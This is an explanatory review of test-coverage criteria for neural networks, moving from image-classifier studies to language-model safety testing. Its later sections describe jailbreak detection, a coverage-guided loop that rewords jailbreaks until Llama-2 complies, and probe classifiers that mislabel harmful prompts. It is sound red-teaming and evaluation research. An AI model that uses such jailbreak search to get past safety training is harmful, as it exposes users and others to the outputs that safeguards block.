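Here *n* is the number of suites. The squared differences add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60/120, or 0.5. Identical rankings would give 1, opposite rankings −1, and unrelated rankings something near 0. Kendall's correlation compares the suites in pairs. The suite with higher coverage has more failures in seven of the ten pairs and fewer in the other three, so the correlation is (7 − 3)/10, or 0.4.

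Five test suites are far too few to show whether coverage predicts failures. If the two were unrelated, all 120 orders of the failure counts would be equally likely, and 27 of them give a Spearman correlation of at least 0.5. With 60 suites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 500 suites, about 0.09 is enough, so a correlation can be significant and still much too weak to help anyone choose a suite. *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) calls a correlation weak below 0.4, moderate from 0.4 to 0.7 and strong from 0.7 to 0.9.

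### Why the suites must be the same size

If the five suites had ranged from 100 to 1,000 images, the correlation would probably have been close to 1. A classifier that errs on 5% of images fails about five times in 100 images and about 50 times in 1,000. Neuron coverage also rises with suite size, because an extra test can cover new neurons and never reduces coverage. Coverage would then seem to predict failures, but the number of images would predict them just as well.

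Code coverage has the same problem in ordinary software. Chen and colleagues report that Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and test effectiveness in Java programs after controlling for test suite size. Namin and Andrews found that coverage in C and C++ programs sometimes correlated with effectiveness among test suites of the same size. A weak correlation for neuron coverage is therefore not much weaker than the one found for code coverage.

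The early experiments on neural networks didn't control for size. To support their criteria, researchers typically added adversarial images to a test set and observed that coverage rose. Chen and colleagues repeated this with k-multisection coverage (KMNC) on ResNet-20, a classifier of small photographs, but also tried adding ordinary images:

| Test suite | KMNC |
| --- | --- |
| 5,000 ordinary images | 58.53% |
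| The same, plus 5,000 adversarial images | 63.83% |
| The same, plus 5,000 other ordinary images | 64.50% |

The ordinary images raised coverage slightly more than the adversarial ones did. In their surprise coverage experiment, Kim, Feldt and Yoo added 5,000 adversarial images to 10,000 ordinary ones, but they also didn't report how much adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead would have changed coverage.

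### Suites that mix ordinary and adversarial inputs

Chen and colleagues then ran the equal-size check on nine network–dataset pairs. Six of the networks classify images, two steer cars, and one, DeepSpeech, recognises spoken words. For each pair and each method of altering inputs, they drew 500 suites at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs), with a random share of adversarial inputs in each suite. They counted each wrong prediction as a failure. The experiments took more than six months.

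These are some of their Spearman correlations between coverage and the share of failures, for suites of 1,000 inputs. SNAC is strong neuron activation coverage, FGSM is a one-step gradient attack, and CW is the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Network | Alteration | Neuron coverage | KMNC | SNAC | Surprise coverage (LSA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5 (digits) | FGSM | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
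| ResNet-20 (photographs) | FGSM | −0.34 | −0.34 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| ResNet-20 (photographs) | CW | −0.25 | −0.49 | 0.14 | 0.68 |
| Dave (driving) | Parts of the view blocked | 0.20 | −0.01 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Dave (driving) | Lighting changed | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.65 | 0.95 |
| DeepSpeech (words) | Altered audio | −0.77 | −0.49 | 0.19 | 0.81 |

The two rows for Dave are a good reason not to rely on any of the three criteria that count neurons. The rows differ only in the kind of alteration, yet SNAC's correlation goes from moderately positive to moderately negative. A tester who used SNAC to choose between suites would do fairly well if the dangerous inputs had blocked views and badly if they had unusual lighting.

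Chen and colleagues also correlated coverage with the share of adversarial inputs across all 29 combinations of network and alteration, and the results were nearly the same. KMNC had a positive correlation of at least 0.4 in one combination and a significant negative correlation in 13. SNAC was the best of the five criteria that count neurons, with five correlations of at least 0.4 and three negative ones.

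Part of SNAC's success comes from the use of FGSM as the attack. FGSM isn't designed to keep its changes small, so its images lie further from natural ones and more easily push neurons past their training range. On ResNet-20, SNAC's correlation with the share of adversarial inputs was 0.72 for FGSM but between 0.06 and 0.14 for the three attacks designed to keep changes small. An evaluation that uses only FGSM will therefore make SNAC and boundary coverage look better than they are.

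Chen and colleagues also ran a small test of sign-sign coverage, using 200 suites of 1,000 inputs, one photograph classifier (VGG-16) and the CW attack. Coverage had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of adversarial inputs, so suites with more of these inputs tended to have lower coverage. Because the test measured only adversarial inputs in a single setting, it provides limited evidence about faults in general. The result still counts against the hope that a stricter criterion borrowed from avionics would do better.

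### The case for surprise coverage

Likelihood-based surprise coverage (LSA) looks much better in the table, with at least a moderate positive correlation on five of the nine pairs. Chen and colleagues conclude that comparing a test with the training data is more promising than counting the neurons it covers.

The result depends heavily on the upper bound on surprise, which Chen and colleagues had set at the highest value in the whole collection. When they lowered it to exclude the most surprising tenth, the correlations with the share of adversarial inputs changed as follows:

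| Network | Original bound | Lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LeNet-5 | 0.91 to 0.92 | −0.23 to 0.08 |
| VGG-16 | −0.01 to 0.31 | −0.75 to −0.72 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.54 to 0.71 | −0.86 to −0.83 |
| ResNet-32 | −0.25 to −0.16 | −0.13 to −0.05 |

Adversarial inputs probably filled the buckets at the top of the range, which ordinary inputs seldom reach, and stopped adding to coverage once the bound excluded those buckets. Nobody has a rule for choosing the bound, so a tester could get either a strong positive or a strong negative correlation on ResNet-20 by changing it, and could defend either choice.

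Surprise coverage also did poorly on harder tasks. On the network that sorts photographs into 100 classes and on both ImageNet networks, its correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.19. Chen and colleagues point out that LSA compares an input only with training data that has the label the network predicts. If the network is often wrong, LSA often compares inputs with training data from the wrong class.

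### Suites of natural inputs only

In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, Li and colleagues (2019) had already separated natural errors from adversarial ones, though they used only two datasets. They found no correlation between structural coverage, which counts the parts of the network that the tests exercise, and the number of natural inputs the network got wrong.

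*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) summarises the suggestion that such criteria may be too coarse for adversarial inputs and too fine for natural errors. For example, if one ordinary image puts a neuron's activation between 0.4 and 0.5, that section of its range counts as covered, although many adversarial inputs may produce an activation in the same section. Natural errors are rare, so covering most of the remaining sections finds none.

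Chen and colleagues got similar results to Li and colleagues in a larger study. They drew 500 suites of natural inputs for each network and calculated 61 correlations between coverage and the share of failures. None reached 0.4. Of the 61, 45 were not significant, 13 were weakly positive and three were negative. The correlations for LSA-based surprise coverage, which had done very well with adversarial inputs, ranged from −0.21 to 0.12.

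Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker correlations to the small number of natural failures. LeNet-5 classifies 98.68% of the digits correctly, so a suite of 1,000 contains only about 13 failures. But this can't be the whole explanation, because their two ImageNet networks misclassify about a third of images, and the correlations on those networks were also between −0.21 and 0.19.

The way they drew the suites matters more. Random suites from one pool differ only by chance. With an error rate of 35%, about two-thirds of suites of 1,000 inputs would contain between 335 and 365 failures. The check therefore tests whether coverage can detect a difference of a few per cent between suites that are almost equally good. The difference would be much larger between a suite of photographs taken in daylight and one taken over a whole year, and a criterion might detect that difference even if it fails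 this check.

Xie and colleagues came closer to that situation when they evaluated neuron path coverage, because they built test suites with increasing numbers of misclassified natural images. Neuron coverage (at a threshold of 0.5) and KMNC both rose with the number of natural errors, and responded better to natural errors than to adversarial ones. Distance-based surprise coverage showed the opposite pattern.

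This is evidence against the claim that neuron coverage never responds to natural errors, but it is of little practical use to a tester. Xie and colleagues selected the images by whether the network had misclassified them, which requires labels, and a tester who has labels can count the failures directly. Misclassified images may also be more unusual than others, in which case coverage would rise for any suite of unusual images, even those the network classified correctly.

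*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) raises a different objection, claiming to falsify the result for natural inputs. It measures coverage of combinations of values in the data, and argues that this is equivalent to considering the network's input layer. This may well be a useful way to compare datasets, but Li and colleagues were criticising coverage of neurons inside the network. The combinatorial measure would give a trained network and an untrained one the same score, so it can't support the idea that hidden activations reveal what the tests have missed.

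### Coverage and robustness

Dong and colleagues asked whether networks with higher coverage are more robust. They trained 25 networks on digits and small photographs, attacked each one with three methods, and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, which gave 100 networks including the originals. They then measured each network's coverage on the same standard test set and used Kendall's rank correlation to compare it with two estimates of robustness.

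One estimate, the CLEVER score, approximates the smallest change to an input that could alter the network's answer, so a higher score indicates a more robust network. The other, the Lipschitz constant, limits how much the output can change for a given change in the input. Neuron coverage had a negative correlation with the CLEVER score (−0.16 to −0.29) and no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Ignoring ties, a correlation of −0.29 means that the network with higher coverage had the lower CLEVER score in about 65% of pairs. Only SNAC correlated positively with the CLEVER score, weakly and only on the photographs.

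The design holds the suite constant and varies the network, so it can't show which of two suites will find more faults. Networks also differ in how many neurons they have and in the usual range of their activations. Both affect coverage, so two equally robust networks could get quite different scores on the same images. Correlations for the GoogLeNet networks, which have wider layers, were often the opposite of those for the LeNet and VGG networks.

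A second comparison is more relevant to developers, who test a network partly to get images for retraining. Dong and colleagues measured how much the new adversarial images raised coverage and how much retraining on them raised robustness. The only significant correlation between the two increases was negative, for top-k coverage on the photographs. They suggest that retraining may in effect produce a new model, whereas fixing a bug leaves the rest of a program unchanged.

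Dong and colleagues also found that neuron coverage, KMNC, top-k coverage and both kinds of surprise correlate positively with one another. If several of these scores rise together, the tester has probably measured much the same thing several times.

### Counting faults instead of failures

All of these studies count wrong answers or measure robustness, and none counts faults. In the five-suite example, D has the most failures, with nine. Suppose they are all sevens with a bar through them, which the network reads as fours, while E's six failures come from five different faults. E is then much more useful to the developer. If suites A to E reveal 3, 2, 4, 1 and 5 faults, D goes from the best suite to the worst, and the correlation with coverage falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

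Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, therefore grouped failures into estimated faults. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect every training and test image that the network misclassifies.
2. Describe each image by 512 features from VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, and add the true label and the wrong one.
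3. Compress these descriptions to fewer dimensions and look for dense clusters.
4. Treat each cluster as one fault, and discard images that belong to no cluster.

For LeNet-5 on digits, 9,270 failures produced only 85 clusters. Counting failures would reward a suite for finding the same cluster over and over.

To check that a cluster behaves like a fault, they retrained two photograph classifiers on 85% of one cluster together with the original training data, and tested them on the remaining 15%. They did this for the ten largest clusters of each network. The networks had misclassified all of these images before:

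| Network | Accuracy on the rest of the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12-layer network | 66.64% | 27.74% |
| ResNet20 | 69% | 29.80% |

The gap is good evidence that the clusters group related failures. The clusters aren't completely separate faults, since retraining on one also corrected more than a quarter of the images in the others. Some of those corrections may be unrelated to the cluster used, because any retraining changes some of a network's answers. Retraining on the original data alone would have shown how many.

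Aghababaeyan and colleagues then drew 60 suites at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 natural images, for six pairs of a network and a dataset. They compared seven coverage criteria with two measures of how varied the images are. The table gives the number of settings, out of 30, in which each measure had a significant positive correlation with the number of faults:

| Measure | Settings |
| --- | --- |
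| Geometric diversity of the images | 30 |
| Standard deviation of the image features | 10 |
| KMNC | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Surprise coverage (LSA) | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| SNAC | 2 |
| Surprise coverage (DSA) | 0 |

The coverage criteria had significant positive correlations with faults in 18 of 210 settings. Chance alone would produce about five, so a few of the correlations may be real, but the results are erratic. On LeNet-1, boundary coverage had a correlation of −0.30 for suites of 100 images and 0.32 for suites of 200. Both are significant, but they have opposite signs, so they provide no sensible rule for choosing suites.

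### What geometric diversity measures

Geometric diversity also uses VGG-16's features. It treats each image's features as an arrow and calculates the squared volume that the arrows span:

geometric diversity = determinant of (*V* × *V* transposed)

Each row of *V* holds the features of one image. Suppose the only features were "Nose" and "Red". A face at (0.9, 0.1) and a car at (0.1, 0.9) point in very different directions, and their diversity is 0.64. Two cars at (0.1, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.9) point in almost the same direction, and their diversity is 0.008. A duplicate image reduces the diversity to zero, so the tester has to remove duplicates first. The suite also can't contain more images than features.

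Calculating geometric diversity doesn't require running the network under test. This makes it three to five times faster than surprise coverage, and testers can use it on a model whose internals are secret. But a test suite also gets the same score for every network. Geometric diversity can therefore help testers choose varied images, but it can't reveal that a particular network has a weakness those images haven't reached.

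Its 30 out of 30 includes correlations that Chen and colleagues would call weak: those for both digit classifiers, the clothing classifier and the 12-layer photograph classifier were all between 0.25 and 0.39. The result also depends on counting clusters, because in preliminary experiments neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of misclassified images.

The result may also be circular, because VGG-16's features determine both the diversity score and the clusters that count as faults. A suite spread widely over those features might touch more clusters regardless of the network's weaknesses. To check this, Aghababaeyan and colleagues clustered the whole test set, including inputs the network classified correctly, and tested whether suites that touched more of those clusters also touched more faults. They found no significant positive correlation in eight comparisons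 on two networks. This makes the circular explanation less likely, but a stricter check would define the faults with features from a different network. Some researchers also object to treating diversity as a sign of a good suite at all, but this study did test whether diversity predicts faults.

The disagreement over surprise coverage mostly disappears when the studies are compared on the same type of input. Chen and colleagues found strong correlations on adversarial inputs but almost none on natural ones, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues, who used only natural inputs, also found almost none. For natural images, the evidence against using any of these criteria to predict failures or faults is fairly consistent, apart from the trend that Xie and colleagues report.

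### The defence that coverage measures adequacy

A defender of coverage could object that these studies judge it by how well it predicts faults, when it is meant to measure *adequacy*, or how thoroughly the tests have exercised a system. A thorough suite finds few faults if there are few to find. Aghababaeyan and colleagues similarly describe code coverage as a way to assess how complete a test suite is, which raises confidence but does not guarantee correctness.

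The reply works for programs. If the bus fare program's line for passengers aged 100 or over had been correct, adding a passenger aged 101 would have found no fault, but the larger suite would still have been better because it tested that line. The increase in coverage would have correctly reflected this improvement without correlating with any faults. A low correlation with faults therefore can't by itself refute a claim about adequacy.

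Using coverage to judge a test suite's adequacy depends on the assumption, which Aghababaeyan and colleagues make explicit, that inputs covering the same part of the system either all fail or all pass. If passengers aged 101 and 102 run the same faulty line in a fare program, both get a wrong fare, so testing one of them is nearly as good as testing both. Neural networks can violate this assumption, because a photograph and its adversarial copy can cover the same neurons even though the network gets only one of them right. On LeNet-1, three of the four attacks that Ma and colleagues tried left top-k coverage unchanged, so by that criterion the original suite had already tested everything that the altered images exercise.

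An adequate suite should also score higher than one with an obvious gap. But Aghababaeyan and colleagues found no correlation between coverage and diversity in suites of natural images. Geometric diversity did rise each time they included another class while keeping the suite the same size.

*NCCR* (2025) gives the defence some support. On three LeNet networks, images with the same label produced similar activations, while images with different labels produced clearly different ones. Neuron coverage with a suitable threshold could therefore show that a test suite lacks a class. *NCCR* itself is more critical, concluding that each class has its own natural level of activity and that raising coverage blindly is unreasonable. This is a fair objection to increasing the number of active neurons on each image, but it applies less to collecting images from several classes, which together cover more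 neurons even when each image is ordinary.

A missing class is easy to find, though, because the tester can count the labels. Coverage would be useful if it revealed gaps that the labels don't record. To test this, one could plant a fault that affects only barred sevens, remove all barred sevens from the suite, and give the tester a large unlabelled collection to choose from. If the images that activate uncovered neurons include more barred sevens than a random selection of the same size, coverage measures something about the suite's adequacy. Correlations over randomly drawn suites can't show whether it does.

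### Mostly small image classifiers

The evidence comes mainly from networks that are small by current standards. Aghababaeyan and colleagues used nothing larger than ResNet20. Dong and colleagues included deeper networks, such as ResNet-101, but trained them only on digits and small photographs. The largest networks Chen and colleagues tested were VGG-19 and ResNet-50, and their only network outside vision was the speech recogniser. None of the three groups tested a transformer, the design behind today's language models. *NCCR* still used LeNets in 2025.

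It is risky to assume either that the negative results extend to transformers or that coverage works better there. The correlations changed sign between network families even within image classification, and surprise coverage did worse on the harder datasets.

Repeating the check on a newer model can take less than six months, because the tester can run each input once, store which neurons or sections it covers, and assemble thousands of suites from the stored results. It would be sensible to keep the suites the same size, put natural and adversarial inputs in separate suites, and count groups of related failures as well as individual ones. For a language model, suites with the same number of prompts may still differ in size, because long prompts produce more hidden states than short ones.

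## Measuring how well safety prompts cover a language model

Developers check a language model's safety by sending it harmful requests and seeing whether it refuses. Public benchmarks contain thousands of these requests, but the number of prompts doesn't show whether they probe many weaknesses or the same one over and over. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether existing coverage criteria could help find jailbreaks. RACC, a set of criteria published in 2026 and first called RACA, measures coverage of a small number of directions derived from harmful prompts instead of coverage of neurons.

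### What changes when the input is text

A neuron in a language model has a separate activation for every token in the prompt and the model's output. If a neuron counts as covered when its activation exceeds the threshold on any token, coverage saturates quickly. For example, if a neuron has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold on each token, one 100-token prompt has a 63% chance of covering it, and ten such prompts will almost certainly cover it.

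Profiling a language model on its training data is also impractical. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the hidden states for 8,000 prompts, which they estimated to be 0.0002% of the training data. They therefore ruled out k-multisection coverage (KMNC), boundary coverage, strong activation coverage and surprise coverage. They also ruled out neuron path coverage because it works only on small networks.

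Five criteria remained: neuron coverage (NC), top-k coverage (TKNC), top-k patterns (TKNP), Neural Coverage (NLC) and TensorFuzz coverage (TFC). TFC counts clusters of activations, and an input starts a new cluster if its activations are far enough from all existing ones.

The usual substitute oracle, which expects the same output after a slight change to the input, also doesn't work for text. Slightly darkening a photograph leaves its content intact, but changing one word can turn a dangerous request into a harmless one, and a complete rewording can preserve the meaning. Testers therefore use paraphrases, and somebody has to check that the meaning survived.

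Testers also need to judge the answers by their meaning. An answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless or harmless, so counting non-refusals doesn't give the number of harmful answers.

### Ordinary and jailbreak prompts inside the model

Zhou and colleagues first looked at hidden states in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model with 32 *blocks*. Each block has an *attention layer*, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an *MLP layer*, which then processes each token separately. They used 200 prompts of each of four kinds: ordinary instructions, paraphrases of those instructions, harmful requests that the model should refuse, and jailbreak versions of harmful requests. They then grouped the prompts by their hidden states, using a standard clustering method.

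Ordinary prompts and their paraphrases shared a cluster at every depth examined. Harmful requests and jailbreaks started in one cluster but gradually separated, and were clearly apart by the last block examined. This suggests that hidden states contain some information about how the model will respond. But the jailbreaks contained text added by an automated attack, so the clusters may partly reflect that text.

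For the coverage experiments, they built suites around 1,500 ordinary prompts and compared four models, from OPT-125M to Gemma-2-27B-it. They either added 500 prompts of another kind or swapped them in for 500 of the ordinary ones. The table gives the average change in coverage across the four models, measured in the attention layers:

| Criterion | Paraphrases added | Jailbreaks added | Paraphrases swapped in | Jailbreaks swapped in |
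| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NC | 3.2% | 15.2% | −4.0% | 10.7% |
| TKNC | 7.5% | 17.4% | −5.6% | 5.6% |
| TKNP | 33.0% | 33.0% | −0.2% | −0.3% |
| TFC | 24.1% | 45.9% | −5.6% | 15.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 44.0% | 0.7% | 41.0% |

TKNP is useless here because almost every prompt produces a new pattern. Adding 500 prompts to a set of 1,500 raises the number of patterns by a third, whatever the prompts contain. NLC responds most strongly to jailbreaks on average, but it rises by 109% on OPT-125M and only 5% on Llama-2. Zhou and colleagues conclude that NC and TKNC are the most dependable of the five criteria.

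The experiment has no suite that adds 500 more ordinary prompts. That control matters because in an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, ordinary images raised KMNC slightly more than adversarial ones did. The swapped suites partly make up for the missing control, since they all have 1,500 prompts. NC still rose by 10.7% in the attention layers when jailbreaks replaced ordinary prompts, so suite size alone doesn't explain the increase.

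The effect is harder to interpret. NC rose most, by 24.1%, on Pythia-12B, which has had no safety training. The jailbreaks had no learned refusals to get around in that model, so the extra coverage must have another cause. Zhou and colleagues suggest that, in such models, it may come from the jailbreaks' unusual templates and instructions or from more varied outputs. The same could be true of much of the rise in the safety-trained models.

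### Layers and tokens

Zhou and colleagues compared layers by how much more coverage they gained from jailbreaks than from paraphrases. For NC, the difference was 6.0% to 19.3% in the attention layers and 0.8% to 4.3% in the MLP layers. When jailbreaks replaced ordinary prompts, NC in the MLP layers fell by 0.5% on average.

The researchers attribute the attention layers' advantage to their ability to relate distant parts of a prompt. Saturation is another possible cause. On Pythia, the ordinary prompts already covered 93% of the MLP neurons, so more prompts could have raised the score by at most about 7.5%. But saturation can't be the whole explanation, because adding jailbreaks raised Gemma's MLP score by only 1.5%, even though it started at 52%.

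NC separated the kinds of prompt best in the middle blocks, for instance blocks 5 to 21 in Llama-2. TKNC separated them slightly better in the early blocks, but the differences between blocks were small.

They also measured coverage at the prompt's last token and at each of the first ten tokens the model generated. The last prompt token worked best, and it is a natural choice because attention gives it access to everything before it. On the three larger models, the difference between jailbreaks and paraphrases shrank as the model generated more text.

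The tester conveniently needs only one pass through the model and no generated answer. The score therefore describes how the model processes a prompt, and of two prompts with similar scores, one may still lead to a refusal and the other to a harmful answer.

### A detector with 93.61% accuracy

Zhou and colleagues then tried three applications. The first is a detector that counts the active neurons in each block's attention layer and passes the counts to a small classifier. For OPT-125M, which has 12 blocks, the classifier receives 12 numbers per prompt. They trained it on 2,500 ordinary prompts and 2,500 jailbreaks, leaving out one attack method, GCG, to test whether the detector would recognise jailbreaks made with it.

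| Test prompts | OPT-125M | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Pythia-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, from the training source | 97.0% | 95.6% | 94.6% |
| Jailbreaks, from the training source | 91.4% | 97.0% | 99.4% |
| Ordinary, from TruthfulQA | 95.5% | 91.4% | 82.1% |
| Jailbreaks made with GCG | 88.5% | 86.0% | 77.0% |
| Jailbreaks made with DeepInception | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreaks made with Masterkey | 99.0% | 93.5% | 97.0% |
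| Average | 95.2% | 93.9% | 91.7% |

The average over the three models is 93.61%. The other detectors did much worse, mostly because each failed completely on some kind of prompt. For example, a filter that flags improbable text accepted nearly all ordinary prompts but caught none of the DeepInception or Masterkey jailbreaks.

Jailbreaks are rare in use, so a detector with an average accuracy above 90% can still flag far more harmless prompts than jailbreaks. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts are jailbreaks. If the Llama-2 detector performed as well as it did on prompts from its training sources, it would catch 97 of the jailbreaks and also flag about 4,400 harmless prompts.

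For comparison, Zhou and colleagues built a second detector from their method of clustering hidden states, which had cleanly separated the kinds of prompt. On Llama-2 it caught at least 98% of the jailbreaks in every set, but it also classified all 817 TruthfulQA questions as attacks. Clusters that separate jailbreaks from one collection of ordinary prompts can therefore misclassify ordinary prompts from another.

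The second application sorts prompts by how much coverage each one adds. A prompt counts as redundant if it adds less than a paraphrase does on average. With 500 paraphrases and 500 jailbreaks, this rule sorted between 83.6% and 90.6% of the prompts correctly, depending on the model.

In the third, a program used GPT-4 to reword jailbreaks and carried the version that added the most coverage into the next round. After five rounds it had found 32 successful jailbreaks of Llama-2, compared with 12 when it chose versions at random. Most image studies lacked this kind of comparison, with and without coverage feedback. However, some of the gap is probably luck, because the counts were already 6 and 2 after the first round, before coverage had influenced which versions to reword.

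### Why telling two kinds of prompt apart isn't enough

A detector can succeed by using any difference between its two training sets, including one that has nothing to do with harm. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied this with simple classifiers that read a prompt's last hidden state and label it harmful or harmless. Trained and tested on prompts from the same collections, the classifiers were more than 98% accurate. The researchers then tested them on harmful prompts from two other collections:

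| Model | Harmful training prompts | Same collections | HarmBench | AdvBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so an accuracy of 0.5% means the classifier labelled almost every harmful request as harmless. The larger model did no better than the smaller one.

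A word-counting classifier with no access to the model was usually more than 95% accurate on the original collections, so wording alone could separate them well. Wang and colleagues then replaced the harmful content with innocent content but kept the sentence structure, so a request about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers labelled only 8% to 37% of these prompts harmless, depending on the model and the collections. When the researchers also reworded the innocent prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers had largely learned the phrasing of the harmful collections. They also reacted to alarming words, and wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of a set of safe prompts that included questions such as how to kill a Python process.

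Zhou and colleagues' detector held up much better on new collections of prompts, so it may rely on a more general signal. Testing this would require harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, which their test sets don't include.

A coverage criterion should measure how thoroughly a suite tests a model, which even a perfect detector would not do. Suppose one suite contains 500 rewordings of a single jailbreak, and another contains 500 jailbreaks that exploit 50 different weaknesses. The detector would flag all 1,000 prompts, but only the second suite is a thorough test. A useful criterion has to give the second suite a clearly higher score. The experiments with paraphrases don't show whether NC would, because they used only rewordings of ordinary prompts. A suite's adequacy depends on the jailbreaks it lacks, and those belong to neither of the two kinds of prompt used to train the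 detector.

### RACC's six criteria

RACC addresses part of this problem by ignoring most of what happens in the model. It works as follows:

1. Collect 100 harmful prompts, the *calibration set*, taking successful jailbreaks first.
2. Run them through the model and record hidden states from four middle layers, numbers 15 to 18 of 32.
3. For each layer, use *principal component analysis* to find 64 directions. The first is the direction along which the hidden states vary most, the second is the one along which they vary most at right angles to the first, and so on.
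4. For each test prompt, measure how far its hidden state extends along each direction.
5. Compute six coverage scores in each layer and average them over the four layers.

The measurement in step 4 is a dot product:

activation of a direction = sum of (hidden state entry × direction entry)

With their default settings, the six criteria are:

- SFC = (directions that exceed 5.0 on at least one prompt) / 64
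- TKFC = (directions that are among the two strongest on at least one prompt) / 64
- FIC = (sections that at least one prompt reaches, added up over all directions) / (10 × 64)
- SCC = (clusters that contain at least one test prompt) / 32
- PCC = (pairs of directions that both exceed 2.5 on the same prompt) / 2,016
- CBC = (clusters with at least one test prompt further than 8.0 from their centre) / 32

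The first three criteria are NC, TKNC and KMNC, applied to directions instead of neurons. FIC takes the range of each direction from the calibration set, so nobody has to profile the training data. The clusters in SCC and CBC are groups of similar prompts. PCC counts cases where two things are active on the same input, which neuron coverage misses in the picture of the clown.

Suppose there are only three directions, and three prompts give these activations:

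| Prompt | Deception | Violence | Privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 6.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Paraphrase of the first | 5.5 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Different request | 1.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

The first prompt gives an SFC of 1/3, because only deception exceeds 5.0, and a PCC of 1/3, because deception and privacy both exceed 2.5. The paraphrase changes neither score. The different request raises both to 2/3. A paraphrase can still raise FIC, since 6.0 and 5.5 may fall in different sections of the range.

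The revised version of RACC gives themes for five of the directions in Vicuna-7B, an open chat model: deception, harassment, sexual content, violence and self-harm. A prompt on one of these topics isn't necessarily harmful. One prompt illustrating the sexual content direction asks what sexual harassment is and what it implies. In another example, the prompt that raised PCC the most asks how the model protects user data from hackers.

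The method makes this likely because it applies principal component analysis to a calibration set that contains only harmful prompts. The analysis therefore finds how harmful prompts differ from one another, not how they differ from harmless ones.

### Padding the suites

RACC's developers tested it on three models: Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and a 7B version of Qwen. They drew harmful prompts from SorryBench, which has more than 400 prompts in 44 categories, and from the toxic part of ORBench, which has thousands of prompts in ten categories. They started with a plain suite of harmful prompts and enlarged it in four ways. They argue that coverage under a good criterion should rise most when successful jailbreaks are added, less for other new harmful prompts, and hardly at all for paraphrases or harmless instructions.

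The first version reports these average changes, where "neuron criteria" means the average of NC, TKNC, TKNP, TFC and NLC:

| Prompts added | Neuron criteria, SorryBench | RACC, SorryBench | Neuron criteria, ORBench | RACC, ORBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other harmful prompts | 8.75% | 5.82% | 7.90% | 11.02% |
| Paraphrases | 7.77% | 1.74% | 21.65% | 6.74% |
| Harmless instructions | 21.56% | 0.76% | 43.26% | 2.68% |
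| Successful jailbreaks | 9.60% | 7.67% | 12.89% | 17.89% |

The contrast between the neuron criteria and RACC on harmless instructions persists when the test set stays the same size. When harmless instructions replaced some of the harmful prompts in SorryBench, coverage rose by 16.76% under the neuron criteria and fell by 4.90% under RACC. A team that used the neuron criteria to choose safety tests would end up collecting harmless instructions.

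The neuron criteria worked as intended. They measure how much of the model's activity a suite exercises, and a suite with both harmful and ordinary prompts exercises more of it. Developers who also want to catch a model refusing reasonable requests need harmless prompts in the suite, but those prompts would add nothing to its RACC score.

The average of 21.56% also combines very different scores. Plain NC contributed almost nothing because it had already reached 0.99 to 1.00 with the plain suites and could rise by no more than about 1%. TKNC rose by 28%, but from about 1% of neurons, an increase of around 0.3 percentage points. On Qwen with SorryBench, TKNP rose by exactly 25% for each of the four enlarged suites, so it measured only the number of prompts.

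NC does not always saturate on a language model. Using 1,500 ordinary prompts and the same threshold of 0.25, Zhou and colleagues measured an NC of only 0.51 in the attention layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat and 0.77 in the MLP layers. They used one token per prompt, and a different choice of tokens or activations could explain much of the gap. A report of NC for a language model therefore needs to state which tokens and layers it covers.

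Two of RACC's own criteria saturated in the same way. On Qwen, SFC was 0.99 for SorryBench and 1.00 for ORBench, and PCC was 1.00 for both. With ORBench, neither score rose for any of the enlarged suites, including the one with successful jailbreaks. This is probably because the developers used the same thresholds for all three models, although Qwen's activations have a different scale. The revised version can set thresholds from the calibration set, for example at the 90th percentile of its activations.

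TKFC has a related problem. When the developers counted only the strongest direction on each prompt, Vicuna scored 1/64 for every suite, which means the same direction in each layer was strongest on every prompt.

### Does RACC respond to jailbreaks?

RACC's developers claim that successful jailbreaks raise its scores more than ordinary harmful prompts do. In the first version's results, all six criteria rose more for jailbreaks on ORBench, and five of the six did on SorryBench. The exception was SFC, the simplest criterion, which rose by an average of 5.01% for jailbreaks and 5.18% for other harmful prompts.

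The claim looks weaker when one follows a single model through the experiments. Vicuna-7B on SorryBench appears in several of them, and the average of RACC's six criteria rose as follows:

| Experiment | Other harmful prompts added | Successful jailbreaks added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First version, main comparison | 7.62% | 7.63% |
| First version, size of the calibration set (at 100 prompts) | 5.76% | 10.20% |
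| First version, each layer separately | 30.98% to 35.60% | 16.00% to 25.60% |
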